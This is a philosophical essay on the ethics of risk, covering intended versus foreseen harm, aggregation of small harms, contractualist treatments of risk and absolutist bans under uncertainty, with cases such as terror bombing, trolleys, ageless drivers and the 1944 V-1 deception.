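Scanlon complains that nobody has given a satisfying theoretical explanation of why the difference between intended and foreseen harm should matter. Moschella's answer comes from the natural-law tradition, in which morality requires people to respect certain basic goods, including life, friendship and knowledge. She gives three reasons why the strictest rules should cover only what we intend:

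- We set our will on what we choose, either as an end or as a means, and this shapes our character in a way that accepting a side effect does not.
- Our choices are entirely under our control, whereas their effects also depend on luck and on what other people do.
- Nobody can avoid doing some unintended damage, because pursuing one good always means neglecting another. A person who stays in to finish a paper may hurt the friends who had invited her to dinner.

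The third reason, which bears most directly on roads and medicines, is that everyone can obey an absolute ban on intentional killing, but not an absolute ban on imposing risks. This is a good argument that any absolute prohibition must be narrow, but it doesn't show that intention is the right way to narrow it. A ban on acts that are almost certain to kill a particular person would be nearly as easy to obey.

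Moschella's narrow definition of intention also creates a problem for her. On her account, someone who pushes a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley intends to block it with his body but does not intend his death. Her reason for condemning the push is instead that it's unfair to force this on him. If, as Bennett argued, the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead, the same reasoning seems to show that he does not intend to kill them. Unfairness would then be enough to condemn him too, and appealing to his intention would add little.

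Joshua Stuchlik's version of the principle places a "strict moral constraint" on intentionally causing serious harm to innocent people and permits incidental harm more widely (quoted in Degnan's review of *Intention and Wrongdoing*). In that book, Stuchlik (2022) bases the principle on the relationship between agent and victim, using a standard of solidarity that measures how we treat others as fellow human beings. Someone who harms a person intentionally violates this standard by expressing a desire for that person to come to harm, while incidental harm violates it only when it is reckless. The weakness is that solidarity is vague. A consequentialist could say that it requires us to give everybody's welfare equal weight, in which case a foreseen death would be as bad as an intended one.

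A more specific suggestion is that using people is a separate wrong. Delaney points out that even if both bombers intend civilian deaths in a broad sense, we could still say that only the terror bomber uses his victims. An advantage of this view is that we can ask what role the civilians play in the raid without examining the pilot's private thoughts. But Delaney admits that a civilian under the bombs is unlikely to care much about the difference.

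Thomson doubted that using the victim makes a killing worse. She imagined a subway workman with a train coming towards him. He could save himself by pulling another workman out of an alcove and taking his place, by forcing his way into the alcove and crushing the man there, or by shoving someone in front of the train to stop it. Only the third uses the victim, but she thought all three were equally bad. Perhaps they are, but in each case one innocent person dies so that another can live, which is enough to make the act wrong. Defenders of the doctrine need the idea of using people mainly when a killing would save many more people than it kills, and Thomson's example does not test such cases.

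### The same bombs and the same dead

Suppose two pilots fly identical raids on a town, with the same 1,000 deaths and 20,000 lives saved as before, and both destroy its factory. One pilot wants to destroy the factory, while the other wants to cause panic. If intention by itself can make an act wrong, the second pilot acts wrongly even though nobody on the ground could tell the raids apart. In another case, there is no factory, and the raid can shorten the war only by killing civilians and frightening the rest.

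| | Factory destroyed, but the pilot wants panic | No factory, so only the deaths can shorten the war |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | As permissible as the raid flown for the factory | Usually wrong because unnecessary, but perhaps not always |
| Scanlon | Permissible if a raid on the factory alone would be | Wrong, because the deaths cannot serve as the justification |
| Kershnar and Kelly | Same verdict on both pilots | Wrong unless the benefit can override 1,000 rights |
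| FitzPatrick | Permissible, because the factory could justify the raid | Wrong, because nothing else could justify it |
| Moschella | Wrong | Wrong |

Moschella defends her verdict on the first case with a variation on the trolley problem. The person on the side track is a local politician whose policies you think harmful. You could turn the trolley only to save the five, or partly to be rid of her. Afterwards, you can honestly tell her widower that politics had nothing to do with it only if you acted solely to save the five. This difference would surely matter to him. But it doesn't follow that the five should have died because the only person near the switch had a grudge. The widower has reason to resent you, as Thomson would expect, but he may still have to admit that you were right to turn the trolley.

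A second pair of bombers is a problem for Thomson's diagnosis. Wołk discusses an example by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in which a terror bomber stands to make money from her raid but ignores this and kills civilians only to reduce the total number of deaths. A tactical bomber doesn't care about civilians or the war and attacks a factory purely for the money. The tactical bomber seems to be the worse person, but many people would still think the terror raid was the worse act. If so, they cannot be condemning terror bombing merely because they confuse the act with the character of the pilot.

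The same example is a problem for Roughley. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, he argues that our intuitions reflect how probable the agent thought the harm was and a separate judgment about the agent's attitudes, so intending has no special role. Probability may well explain much of what we think about regulators. But in the example both bombers are certain that civilians will die, and the terror bomber has the better attitude.

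Intention does not always make a moral difference, even on the traditional view. Uwe Steinhoff, a critic of the doctrine of double effect, discusses two arsonists. One is paid to burn down a house and knows that the person inside will die. The other is paid to kill that person by burning down the house. Both regret the death but want the money. Steinhoff sees no moral difference between them, and Moschella agrees, because callous disregard for a foreseen death can be as bad as intending it. Although the first arsonist does not intend the death, his act fails the doctrine's proportionality condition.

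### What do experiments show about intention?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what "we" think about such cases, and psychologists have tested some of these claims. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe found that disapproval affects what people call intentional. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits, so the company goes ahead and the harm follows. The second story is the same except that the program will help the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

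The chairman has the same aim in both stories, and only the value of the side effect differs. Philosophers call this pattern the "Knobe effect", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gilbert Harman with noticing it in 1976. It doesn't refute double effect, because the doctrine depends on what an agent aims at, and we can identify that aim without using the word "intentionally". The chairman's plan would have succeeded even if the environment had been unharmed, so by the doctrine's test the harm was a side effect.

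Other experiments measure moral verdicts directly. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) gave online volunteers pairs of stories that differed in one respect and asked them to rate each act on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. On average, people rated harm done as a means as worse than the same harm done as a side effect. But only about a third of those who rated the two acts in such a pair differently gave an adequate reason when asked why. About four fifths did so when the pair compared acting with failing to act.

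In a larger study, published in 2007, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected judgments from about 5,000 people. Some 85 percent thought it permissible to turn a trolley away from five people and onto one, but only 12 percent would allow someone to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. These cases differ in several ways, so the researchers also used a more closely matched pair. In both, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a loop of track that leads back to the five. In one version, a heavy man on the loop will stop the trolley when it hits him. In the other, a heavy object will stop it, and a man is standing in front of the object. Hitting the man is a means of saving the five in the first version, and 56 percent permitted the diversion. In the second it is a side effect, and 72 percent permitted it.

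So the distinction seems to affect people's judgments, but the 16-point gap is much smaller than the 73-point gap between the switch and the footbridge. In 2017, Adam Feltz and Joshua May combined 101 studies with about 24,000 participants and similarly found an overall difference between means and side effects, but its size depended mainly on whether the killer had personal contact with the victim. People may therefore be reacting mostly to the push in the footbridge case, which would weaken it as evidence for double effect. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci makes a parallel argument that the standard story of the two bombers leaves their circumstances and psychology so vague that readers may be responding to differences they have imagined.

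We cannot determine from these numbers whether using someone as a means is worse. Most respondents accepted the loop case in which the man is a means, but an absolutist can reply that they were wrong. A judgment also isn't discredited because the person who makes it can't explain it, since people recognize ungrammatical sentences without knowing which rule has been broken. The doctrine may even gain slight support from predicting the verdicts of people who have never heard of it. Moschella adds that much of this research treats moral intuitions as built-in features of the mind, when they might instead come from education and past choices. But if an argument for double effect relies on everyone being able to see the difference between the two kinds of killing, it matters that most people allowed both in the more closely matched pair.

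## Why may people expose strangers to small risks that are sure to kill some of them?

If the defenders of double effect are right that an intended death is harder to justify than a foreseen one, that may be a good reason to reject the lottery, but it doesn't explain why anybody may license the fuel additive. The doctrine still requires a proportionate reason for a foreseen death, and cheaper heating does not look like one. If the fumes were certain to kill ten people whose names everybody knew, few of us would accept the additive, even though their deaths would be a side effect. So if the additive is permissible, it must matter that the risk to each person is small, or that nobody knows who will die.

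### The argument from driving

Many people believe that one death is worse than any number of headaches. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argued that ordinary moral judgments contradict this belief. His argument has the same form as the circle of claims about the additive. Most people think it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and better for those five million to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day.

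Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, explains how Norcross supported two judgments. The first is that one certain death is better than exposing five million people to a tiny risk of death. Suppose you must direct a cloud of deadly gas either towards one person, whom it will certainly kill, or towards five million people, of whom it will kill about five. The chance that nobody in the larger group dies is less than one percent. The second judgment is that exposing five million people to a tiny risk of death is better than letting them all have day-long headaches. It is sensible for somebody with such a headache to accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash by driving to a pharmacy for a painkiller, and it is hard to see how five million sensible trips could add up to something worse than five million headaches. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C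 whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, it follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

Norcross's drivers risk only their own lives. To turn this into a case about strangers, suppose that ten million people each drive to buy a headache remedy, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The number of expected deaths is one, and the chance of at least one death is

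1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

Over a hundred million trips, the expected number of deaths is ten, as with the additive, and somebody will almost certainly die. Yet each driver seems to do nothing wrong.

Norcross (1997) argued in *Comparing Harms* that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to end a large enough finite number of headaches. Most people find this appalling. But most also think that the United States need not impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, although the limit would save many lives a year and would only inconvenience the public. Norcross challenged anyone who holds both views to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and he examined eight candidates.

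Some answers fail fairly quickly. The victims of higher speed limits did not all take part in choosing them, since only about 39 percent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections and many of the people who die on the roads are children. Nor do all the victims benefit, because some die from the extra pollution without going near a car. Even if they all did, that would hardly justify their deaths, just as curing one headache sufferer first would hardly justify killing her to cure the rest.

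Norcross argues that the deaths are no less bad if nobody could, even in principle, identify the people who would have lived under a lower limit. He imagines a dictator who decides to spare one of two condemned prisoners. A truly random device will shut off the poison gas to one of their cells, but the dictator's deputy unplugs it and both men die. There is no fact about which of them the device would have spared, but the deputy's act is still as bad as killing one person.

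Norcross is less convincing on intention. He argues that the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths could separate killing someone to relieve headaches from raising speed limits only if one intended death were worse than any number of foreseen ones, which is absurd. He imagines a bomb hidden in Disneyland that will destroy all life on Earth if it detects anybody in the park at noon. Dick has wandered in, and Jane can prevent the explosion only by shooting him. If she may shoot, Norcross thinks, then an intended death is only a finite number of times worse than a foreseen one, and enough convenience could justify an intended death too. But a person could consistently believe that saving lives can justify an intended killing and that convenience never can, and so accept that Jane may shoot Dick but deny that anybody may kill to relieve headaches.

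He has a better argument in the case of Fred, who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches. On the way he passes a baby drowning in a pond. Fred would neither kill the baby nor intend her death if he walked on, but nearly everybody thinks he must stop. Something besides intention must therefore explain why curing the headaches can't outweigh saving her. One difference from the speed limit is that the baby bears the whole danger.

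### Can small harms add up to a death?

Limited aggregation, which Alex Voorhoeve defends, is the view that harms to different people add up only when each is serious enough to compare with the strongest competing harm. A thousand people facing paralysis might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could, because nobody could reasonably put her own headache ahead of a stranger's life. On this view, Fred must save the baby, however large the town is.

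Norcross argues against this kind of view by comparing a series of harms. He claims that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If each comparison is correct and "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death.

A supporter of limited aggregation can accept each link as a judgment about two groups of people and deny that the links combine, because which claims count depends on what they compete with. But this can make a choice depend on an option that won't be taken, as in one of Norcross's examples. A driver can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks. On the left it will kill one person, in the middle it will break a million people's legs, and on the right it will give ten billion people mild headaches.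 Suppose that if only the middle and right tracks were available, he should choose the middle, because ten billion headaches outweigh a million broken legs. Once the left track is also available, the headaches are too minor to count against the threatened death, so he should go right. Adding a track that he won't use has reversed his choice between the other two, an odd result that some supporters accept.

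Risk makes the difficulty worse, as Lazar's puzzle about headaches suggested. In Dougherty's version, a patient has swallowed a poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. One antidote will certainly save him but leave the headache. Another has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, but otherwise it will save him and cure the headache. It seems permissible to use the riskier antidote, and if so, it is permissible for every later patient in the same position. Over a long enough series of patients, it is almost certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches. But people who reject aggregation think it wrong to cure any number of headaches instead of saving a life.

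Dougherty concludes that the two attitudes are inconsistent and admits he has found no satisfactory way to resolve the conflict. He considers Derek Parfit's remark that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we will take it very many times. This seems right as a warning against careless arithmetic, but following it would lead to the wrong choice about the antidotes. The billionth patient has as much to gain from the riskier drug as the first, and it would be strange to leave her with a headache because of the treatment other people had received.

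Dougherty assumes that if it is wrong to bring about a certain pattern of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that pattern nearly certain. This is more open to question than he allows. Somebody who thinks the pattern is wrong in itself should accept this assumption. But perhaps refusing to rescue a dying person in order to relieve other people's headaches is wrong because of what we would have to tell that person. That reason would not apply to the poisoned patients, because we could tell each of them that we had given them the treatment that was best for them.

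### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists try to build a whole theory on that thought. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* retells Scanlon's best-known example, in which Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his, so we should free him.

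Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints about a risky act before or after its outcome. Beforehand, a person can complain that the additive gives her a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but she must weigh that against a lower heating bill. If complaints are assessed afterwards, anyone the additive killed has a complaint about her death itself.

Scanlon at first measured people's complaints by the harm they ended up suffering, without reducing them for how unlikely that harm had been. Elizabeth Ashford and others objected that this makes contractualism extremely demanding. Aircraft sometimes crash on people in their homes, and a person killed that way has a much stronger complaint against allowing flights than any passenger would have against having to take a train. Scanlon answered that people need only take reasonable precautions, because a ban on all risky behavior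 would be too confining. That is true, but a ban on one additive would only cost each household a little money.

Sophia Reibetanz proposed, as a compromise, that we anticipate the victim's complaint only if we know somebody will be harmed. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* raises a strong objection to this. Suppose a coin toss is certain to benefit one person and harm another. Now add a remote possibility that the coin will land on its edge and harm nobody. Under the compromise, we should then measure the complaints differently, although nothing important has changed. Similarly, it would be strange if the tiny chance that the additive kills nobody made it permissible.

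Other contractualists measure complaints before the outcome. James Lenman observed that there is always some fantastically small chance that kissing your lover will pass on a deadly disease, and it seems morally unobjectionable to do so all the same. Johann Frick gave the most developed defense of this approach, with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

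- The first saves every child but paralyzes one leg of each.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed, and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. About 1,000 will die.
- The third saves 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify.

If we measure complaints afterwards, we must choose the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. Frick thinks we may choose the second. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralyzed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives one child, Ann, 8 for certain, while the second gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same goes for every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was in their interest when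 we had to choose. We can't say this to the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine is certain to fail. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's argument.

Frick's reasoning also suggests why people may impose small risks on strangers who gain nothing from the activity. A pedestrian who never has headaches gains nothing when somebody drives to a pharmacy for headache pills. But if it is sensible to run a one-in-ten-million risk of death to cure one's own headache, then the headache matters more than the risk, and the driver's complaint about having to stay at home is stronger than the pedestrian's complaint about the trip. This seems to me the best defense of ordinary driving, because it explains why the risk must be small and why the purpose of the trip matters. However, if the driver could justify the trip to everybody, it is hard to explain why the pedestrian's family should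 be owed anything when the pedestrian does die.

Rüger objects that the approach gives too much weight to what we happen to know. In his example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose which boxes he shoots at. If he shoots at the one made of ordinary glass, he will kill Zeta, who is inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their stronger glass will save the occupants' lives, but they will be disfigured, and their lives will be worth 9.5 instead of 10. When you can see Zeta, Frick's view and Scanlon's original view agree that you should save her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is about 9.52. Frick's view therefore requires you to let the person in the weak box die.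 Rüger can't see why it should matter that the boxes are opaque.

If you could ask the hostages in the opaque boxes, however, they would all have reason to ask for the option that Rüger rejects, which counts considerably in Frick's favor. The case is more worrying if you could turn on a light. You would have to save Zeta as soon as you saw her, which is worse for each hostage's prospects beforehand, so it would be in everybody's interest for you to leave it off. Similarly, regulators could approve a drug only as long as nobody found out who would react badly to it. Frick partly answers this worry by arguing that we need to spend only a reasonable amount on finding out. With a drug, at least, knowledge usually helps, because doctors can warn the people in danger.

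*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a middle position on which complaints depend on objective chances instead of on our ignorance. It uses Michael Otsuka's variations on the choice between Florida and California. In one, a cloud of dust will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, who has a rare genetic predisposition. That person is already certain to die and can object to this, even though nobody knows who it is. In another, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick the victim at random. Nobody yet faces more than a one-in-forty-million chance of death, so it is permissible to choose California.

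On this view, whether one may license the additive depends on why it kills. If the ten victims have a genetic weakness, the government imposes certain death on ten people for the sake of cheap heating. If their deaths result from chance events in the body, it imposes only a tiny risk on each person. The view avoids rewarding ignorance, but it makes the answer depend on facts about toxicology that regulators usually can't discover. Otsuka himself would spare the Californians in both cases.

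### Identified and statistical lives

Identified victims attract more help than statistical ones. Norcross notes that people donate generously after a television story about a child whose parents can't afford an operation, while a disaster that threatens thousands of children may raise less. He attributes this to psychology, since one child's life is no more important than another's. Frick and others think there is a moral reason for it, because a child who is certain to die without help has a stronger complaint than one who is merely at risk.

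Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that even contractualists who measure complaints after the outcome should sometimes favor the person in front of them. Suppose you must either point a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at somebody and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected deaths are the same, but Zameska would destroy the box. Contractualism is about what we can justify to actual people, and if the box is empty, it contains nobody whose interests could justify pulling the trigger. If someone is inside, destroying the box is no worse than shooting.

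I doubt that this argument works as a general account of statistical lives. Somebody inside the box is as real as the person facing the gun, and he could say that his death was exactly as likely. The argument also doesn't apply to road deaths or the additive, because in those cases we know that the people at risk exist, but not which of them will die. Favoring identified people there would need a different reason, such as the certainty or concentration of the danger they face. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, suggests counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This seems a reasonable direction, since counting only one leaves out something victims care about, but it still requires a way to weigh the two.

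### Repeated risks and concentrated risks

In a blog post called *Conundrum for the day*, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined that science lets people live forever unless a car hits them. An ordinary driver has a small chance of killing a pedestrian in his lifetime, and few people would forbid him to drive. But a driver who never ages is nearly certain to kill somebody eventually. If a driver has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian each year, his chance over fifty years is about half a percent, but over 100,000 years he would kill ten people on average. The puzzle is whether we should take away the ageless driver's license.

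In 2012 the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued that repeating a justified risky act does not by itself make a person more culpable, even if he can be sure that somebody will eventually be hurt. This implies that an immortal driver is not more culpable than a mortal one merely because he drives for longer, since each year of his driving does as much good and carries as much risk as any mortal's. The same reasoning covers a construction company that completes a hundred safe bridges instead of one, knowing that workers will probably die.

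The principle is persuasive as long as the benefits grow with the risks and the risks fall on different people. If somebody imposes a one-in-a-million risk on the same person 700,000 times, that person has about an even chance of dying. Repetition can also change what care requires, because a bus company that runs a million trips can count its crashes and spread the cost of better brakes, which a person making one trip can't do. People who look at the whole series may also find that the benefits were never worth the deaths. The same problem can arise when an army carries out many strikes that each seem proportionate.

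Simons's other principle is that a highly concentrated risk, one that falls heavily on one person or a small group, is especially hard to justify. This helps to explain why Fred must stop for the baby, and why a driver who sees a pedestrian on a crossing may not keep going just because he is in a hurry, although he is permitted to make a hundred million safe trips. The principle applies to foreseen deaths as well as intended ones. It therefore supports many ordinary judgments that people might otherwise credit to the doctrine of double effect, and people who reject that doctrine can accept the principle.

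The principle leaves open how concentrated a risk must be. Absolutists face the same problem when they try to set a probability below which their ban on killing no longer applies.

### Is probability the right measure of risk?

The natural limit is a right that others not impose a high risk of harm on us. Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that this fails if "high risk" means high probability. Suppose that one of 100,000 revolvers holds a single bullet, and somebody picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping neighbor and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000 if the revolvers have six chambers. With enough revolvers, it would be lower than the chance of starting a fatal fire by making toast, yet it would still be wrong to play this form of Russian roulette for fun, while making toast is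 permissible.

David McCarthy instead defends the view that every risk, however small, infringes a right, and that good enough reasons justify the infringement. This implies that making toast infringes the neighbors' rights, and that wanting toast is enough to override them, so rights seem to carry little weight. McCarthy distinguishes making toast from playing Russian roulette on somebody by intention, since the roulette player means to put the other person at risk.

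Smith's reply is also a problem for defenders of double effect. Suppose a man with a broken toaster plays low-risk roulette on his neighbor because somebody has offered to make him toast if he does. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anybody. His act is still outrageous, and a bystander could use force to stop him. The benefit and the probability of death may be the same as when he uses a toaster, so the proportionality condition can't separate the two acts. A defender would have to say that firing a possibly loaded gun at someone is a wrong type of act in itself, and the doctrine does not explain why.

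Smith proposes to measure risk by abnormality as well as by probability. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a toaster caused a fire that killed the neighbor, we would ask what had gone wrong with the wiring, or why nobody raised the alarm. If the neighbor died in the roulette game, there would be nothing more to explain, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith thinks we have a right that others not expose us to a risk of harm if the harm would be too normal a result of what they do. He suggests that this has to do with responsibility, since a death caused by a toaster is partly due to circumstances outside the user's control, whereas the roulette player would be fully responsible.

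The proposal also changes how we count risks that fall on groups. A man can secretly dump a toxic chemical into a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbor, or into a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The chance that the river harms at least one person is about 63 percent. On Smith's account, choosing the river infringes a million people's rights, provided that people normally use the water and harm to any of them would need no special explanation. If only high probabilities of harm infringed rights, he could avoid infringing anybody's by choosing the river. Smith accepts that if fences and trespassing laws kept everybody away from the river, it might be better to dump the chemical there, even though somebody would still probably find a way in and be harmed. He says that people who think the river is always worse need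 to appeal to something other than individual rights.

Smith's account fits driving fairly well, because a fatal crash usually has some special explanation, such as ice or a drunk driver. It does worse with the additive. If the fumes kill whoever happens to breathe slightly more, each death is like one from the revolver's loaded chamber, and licensing the additive infringes ten million people's rights. If only people with a rare condition die, their deaths may be abnormal enough that licensing it infringes nobody's rights. The stricter verdict, which some people will welcome, would also apply to a vaccine that randomly killed one person in a million. Giving it to people who had not agreed to take it would infringe their rights, so even mass vaccination might need consent or a very strong reason. That is a serious drawback if the disease is killing thousands.

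### The flying bombs of 1944

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless aircraft full of explosive, at London. The crews aimed at the center of the city, but many bombs fell short, in the southern suburbs. The Germans relied partly on their spies in Britain to learn where the bombs were falling, and British intelligence controlled those spies. R. V. Jones, a scientist working in intelligence, proposed that the spies send reports suggesting that the bombs were flying too far. The Germans would then keep the range short, and more bombs would fall outside the crowded center. Jones knew that this would tend to keep them falling around Dulwich, where his parents lived. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, opposed the plan, but the deception went ahead.

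It is hard to know how much effect the false reports had. Burri (*A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, 2015) treats the case as a possible exception to the rule against harming innocent people without their consent, and asks when a government may expose some citizens to more risk to reduce the risk to others.

The deaths in the suburbs were foreseen side effects, like the death of the workman on the side track. They were not a means of protecting the center, since the plan would have worked equally well if every bomb had landed in a park. The danger came from Germany, and there were lives on both sides, so aggregation is not a problem. The difficulty is still that the government raised some people's risk of death for the benefit of others. The choice could not be justified to the people of Dulwich as being in their own interest, as it could to the children in Frick's example.

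Suppose the center and the suburbs cover the same area, but four times as many people live in the center.

| | Center (4 million people) | Suburbs (1 million people) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 1 in 1,000 risk each | 1 in 2,000 risk each | 4,500 |
| Deception | 1 in 2,000 risk each | 1 in 1,000 risk each | 3,000 |

A person's risk depends on how many bombs fall in the area, not on how many neighbors he has. A deception that moves bombs from the center to the suburbs therefore raises each suburban resident's risk by one in 2,000 and lowers each central resident's by the same amount. The individual complaints on each side are equally strong, so a contractualist who lets numbers break ties can accept the deception because it protects more people than it endangers.

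Now suppose that the diverted bombs fall on only half of the suburbs. They still cause 500 extra deaths there and prevent 2,000 in the center, but each of the 500,000 people under them now bears an extra risk of one in 1,000, twice the reduction in risk that any central resident gains. If we judge complaints by the risks people face before the outcome, these suburban residents have the strongest complaint, and a strict version of Frick's view forbids the deception. If we judge them by the outcome, each death counts the same as it did when the bombs fell on all the suburbs, and the deception is just as acceptable. The second answer seems more plausible to me, because concentrating the bombs does not increase the number of deaths.

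This is harder to say if the danger is even more concentrated. If the spies could protect the center only by drawing the bombs onto one village, killing all 500 people who lived there, the expected numbers would be the same and the deaths would still be foreseen but not intended. Simons's second principle would make this much harder to justify. Smith's measure is less useful here, because bombs were already falling on the suburbs. A death there needed no special explanation with or without the deception, which changed only the probabilities.

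How concentrated the risk is also affects what else the government could do. If officials knew that the bombs were coming and could quietly move 500 villagers, it would be inexcusable to leave them there. Moving a million people out of the southern suburbs would have been far harder, and a public warning that named those suburbs might have revealed to the Germans that their spies were lying.

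## Can an absolute ban on intentional killing cope with uncertainty?

The officials who misled the Germans could not tell who would die in Dulwich, but they knew they were not aiming at anybody there. An absolutist can accept such a plan if enough lives are at stake, because he bans only the intentional killing of innocent people. Often, though, someone about to kill does not know whether the ban covers the act. A soldier may be unsure whether the man in his sights is a fighter or a farmer with a spade. An absolutist knows what the soldier should do in either case, but he also needs a rule for the soldier who can't tell which it is.

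### A skier who may be a murderer

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem with the case of a skier who will set off an avalanche and kill ten innocent people unless someone shoots him dead. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know they are there. Suppose an absolutist believes that one should kill a culpable attacker to save his victims, but that one must never kill an innocent person who endangers others by accident. The problem is whether the absolutist may shoot if he thinks the skier is probably, but not certainly, a murderer.

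Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that many absolutists would allow the shot even if the skier were innocent. But any absolute ban raises the same question about uncertainty, and Huemer prefers to ask it about Anscombe's view that nobody may ever punish people whom he knows to be innocent. On that view, how sure must a court be of a defendant's guilt before it convicts?

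He considers three answers:

- **Any probability.** The ban applies whenever there is some chance that the act falls under it. But almost every act has some chance of breaking almost any rule, since whatever a person does today might break a promise she has forgotten. No court could convict anybody, and nobody could shoot the skier on any evidence.
- **Certainty.** The ban applies only when the agent is completely sure. But people are almost never completely sure of anything, so the ban would hardly ever apply. A murderer could point to the one-in-a-billion chance that his victim was an assassin in disguise.
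- **A threshold.** The ban applies once the probability passes some limit, and below the limit the good results may justify the act.

Only the threshold looks workable, but it is hard to say where to set it. What reason could there be for choosing 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 or 0.01 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy)? The obvious model is the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considered applying it to killing and concluded that the obstacles could not be overcome.

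In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a probability limit instead of picking one. In his example, a man can go to a big game or help a friend paint her house, and he vaguely remembers promising to help. For an absolutist about promises, keeping one is better than any afternoon's pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. Suppose there is an even chance that he promised. Painting gives him an even chance of keeping a promise and no chance of breaking one. The game gives him an even chance of breaking a promise, and otherwise just a good afternoon. However high he sets his standard for a good result, painting gives him at least as good a chance of meeting it, so he has no reason to choose the game. If the chance that he promised is below one half, the argument fails, because the game gives him a better chance of an afternoon that is at least enjoyable.

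This shows that a limit need not be arbitrary. But Tarsney admits that a limit of one half seems far too lenient for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person. He treats it as the most risk an absolutist could accept, and leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds.

### Two permissible shots that make one forbidden act

A threshold also has trouble with combinations. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, so that an absolutist may shoot a skier to save ten people if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 percent. Now two skiers are coming down different slopes, each about to bury a different group of ten. For each of them the chance of innocence is 4 percent, and the two chances are independent. Taken alone, either shot is permissible. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

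1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

which is 7.84 percent. If the limit applies to everything the absolutist does on the mountain, he may shoot either skier but not both. With 17 such skiers, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is innocent.

Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effects of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The skiers' case is different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is a murderer.

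An absolutist could reply that the limit applies to each shot separately, so the shooter may kill both skiers. Jackson and Smith then suppose that he is skilled enough to hit both with one bullet. That single act would have a 7.84 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and it is hard to believe that he may kill the two men with two bullets but not with one.

Tarsney answers that the single shot still carries out two choices, and that we should judge each on its own. He compares it to pressing a button that both tells a friend a white lie and steals $1,000 from a company for charity. This answer works as long as the marksman could have shot the skiers separately. If he can only hit both or neither, he has a single choice, and he must let all twenty people die. Tarsney accepts this result, although he calls it "extremely counterintuitive".

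Alternatively, an absolutist could add the risks up and say that firing the first shot makes the second wrong. Huemer shows that this would be disastrous for a legal system, though it may seem tolerable for two skiers. Suppose that the limit is a 5 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 0.005 percent. After little more than a thousand convictions, the chance that at least one was mistaken would pass 5 percent, and the courts would have to stop convicting. If each juror instead counted only the risks she had taken herself, a woman who had once convicted a man with a 4 percent chance of being innocent would need to be about 99 percent sure next time, while a new juror beside her would need to be only 95 percent sure.

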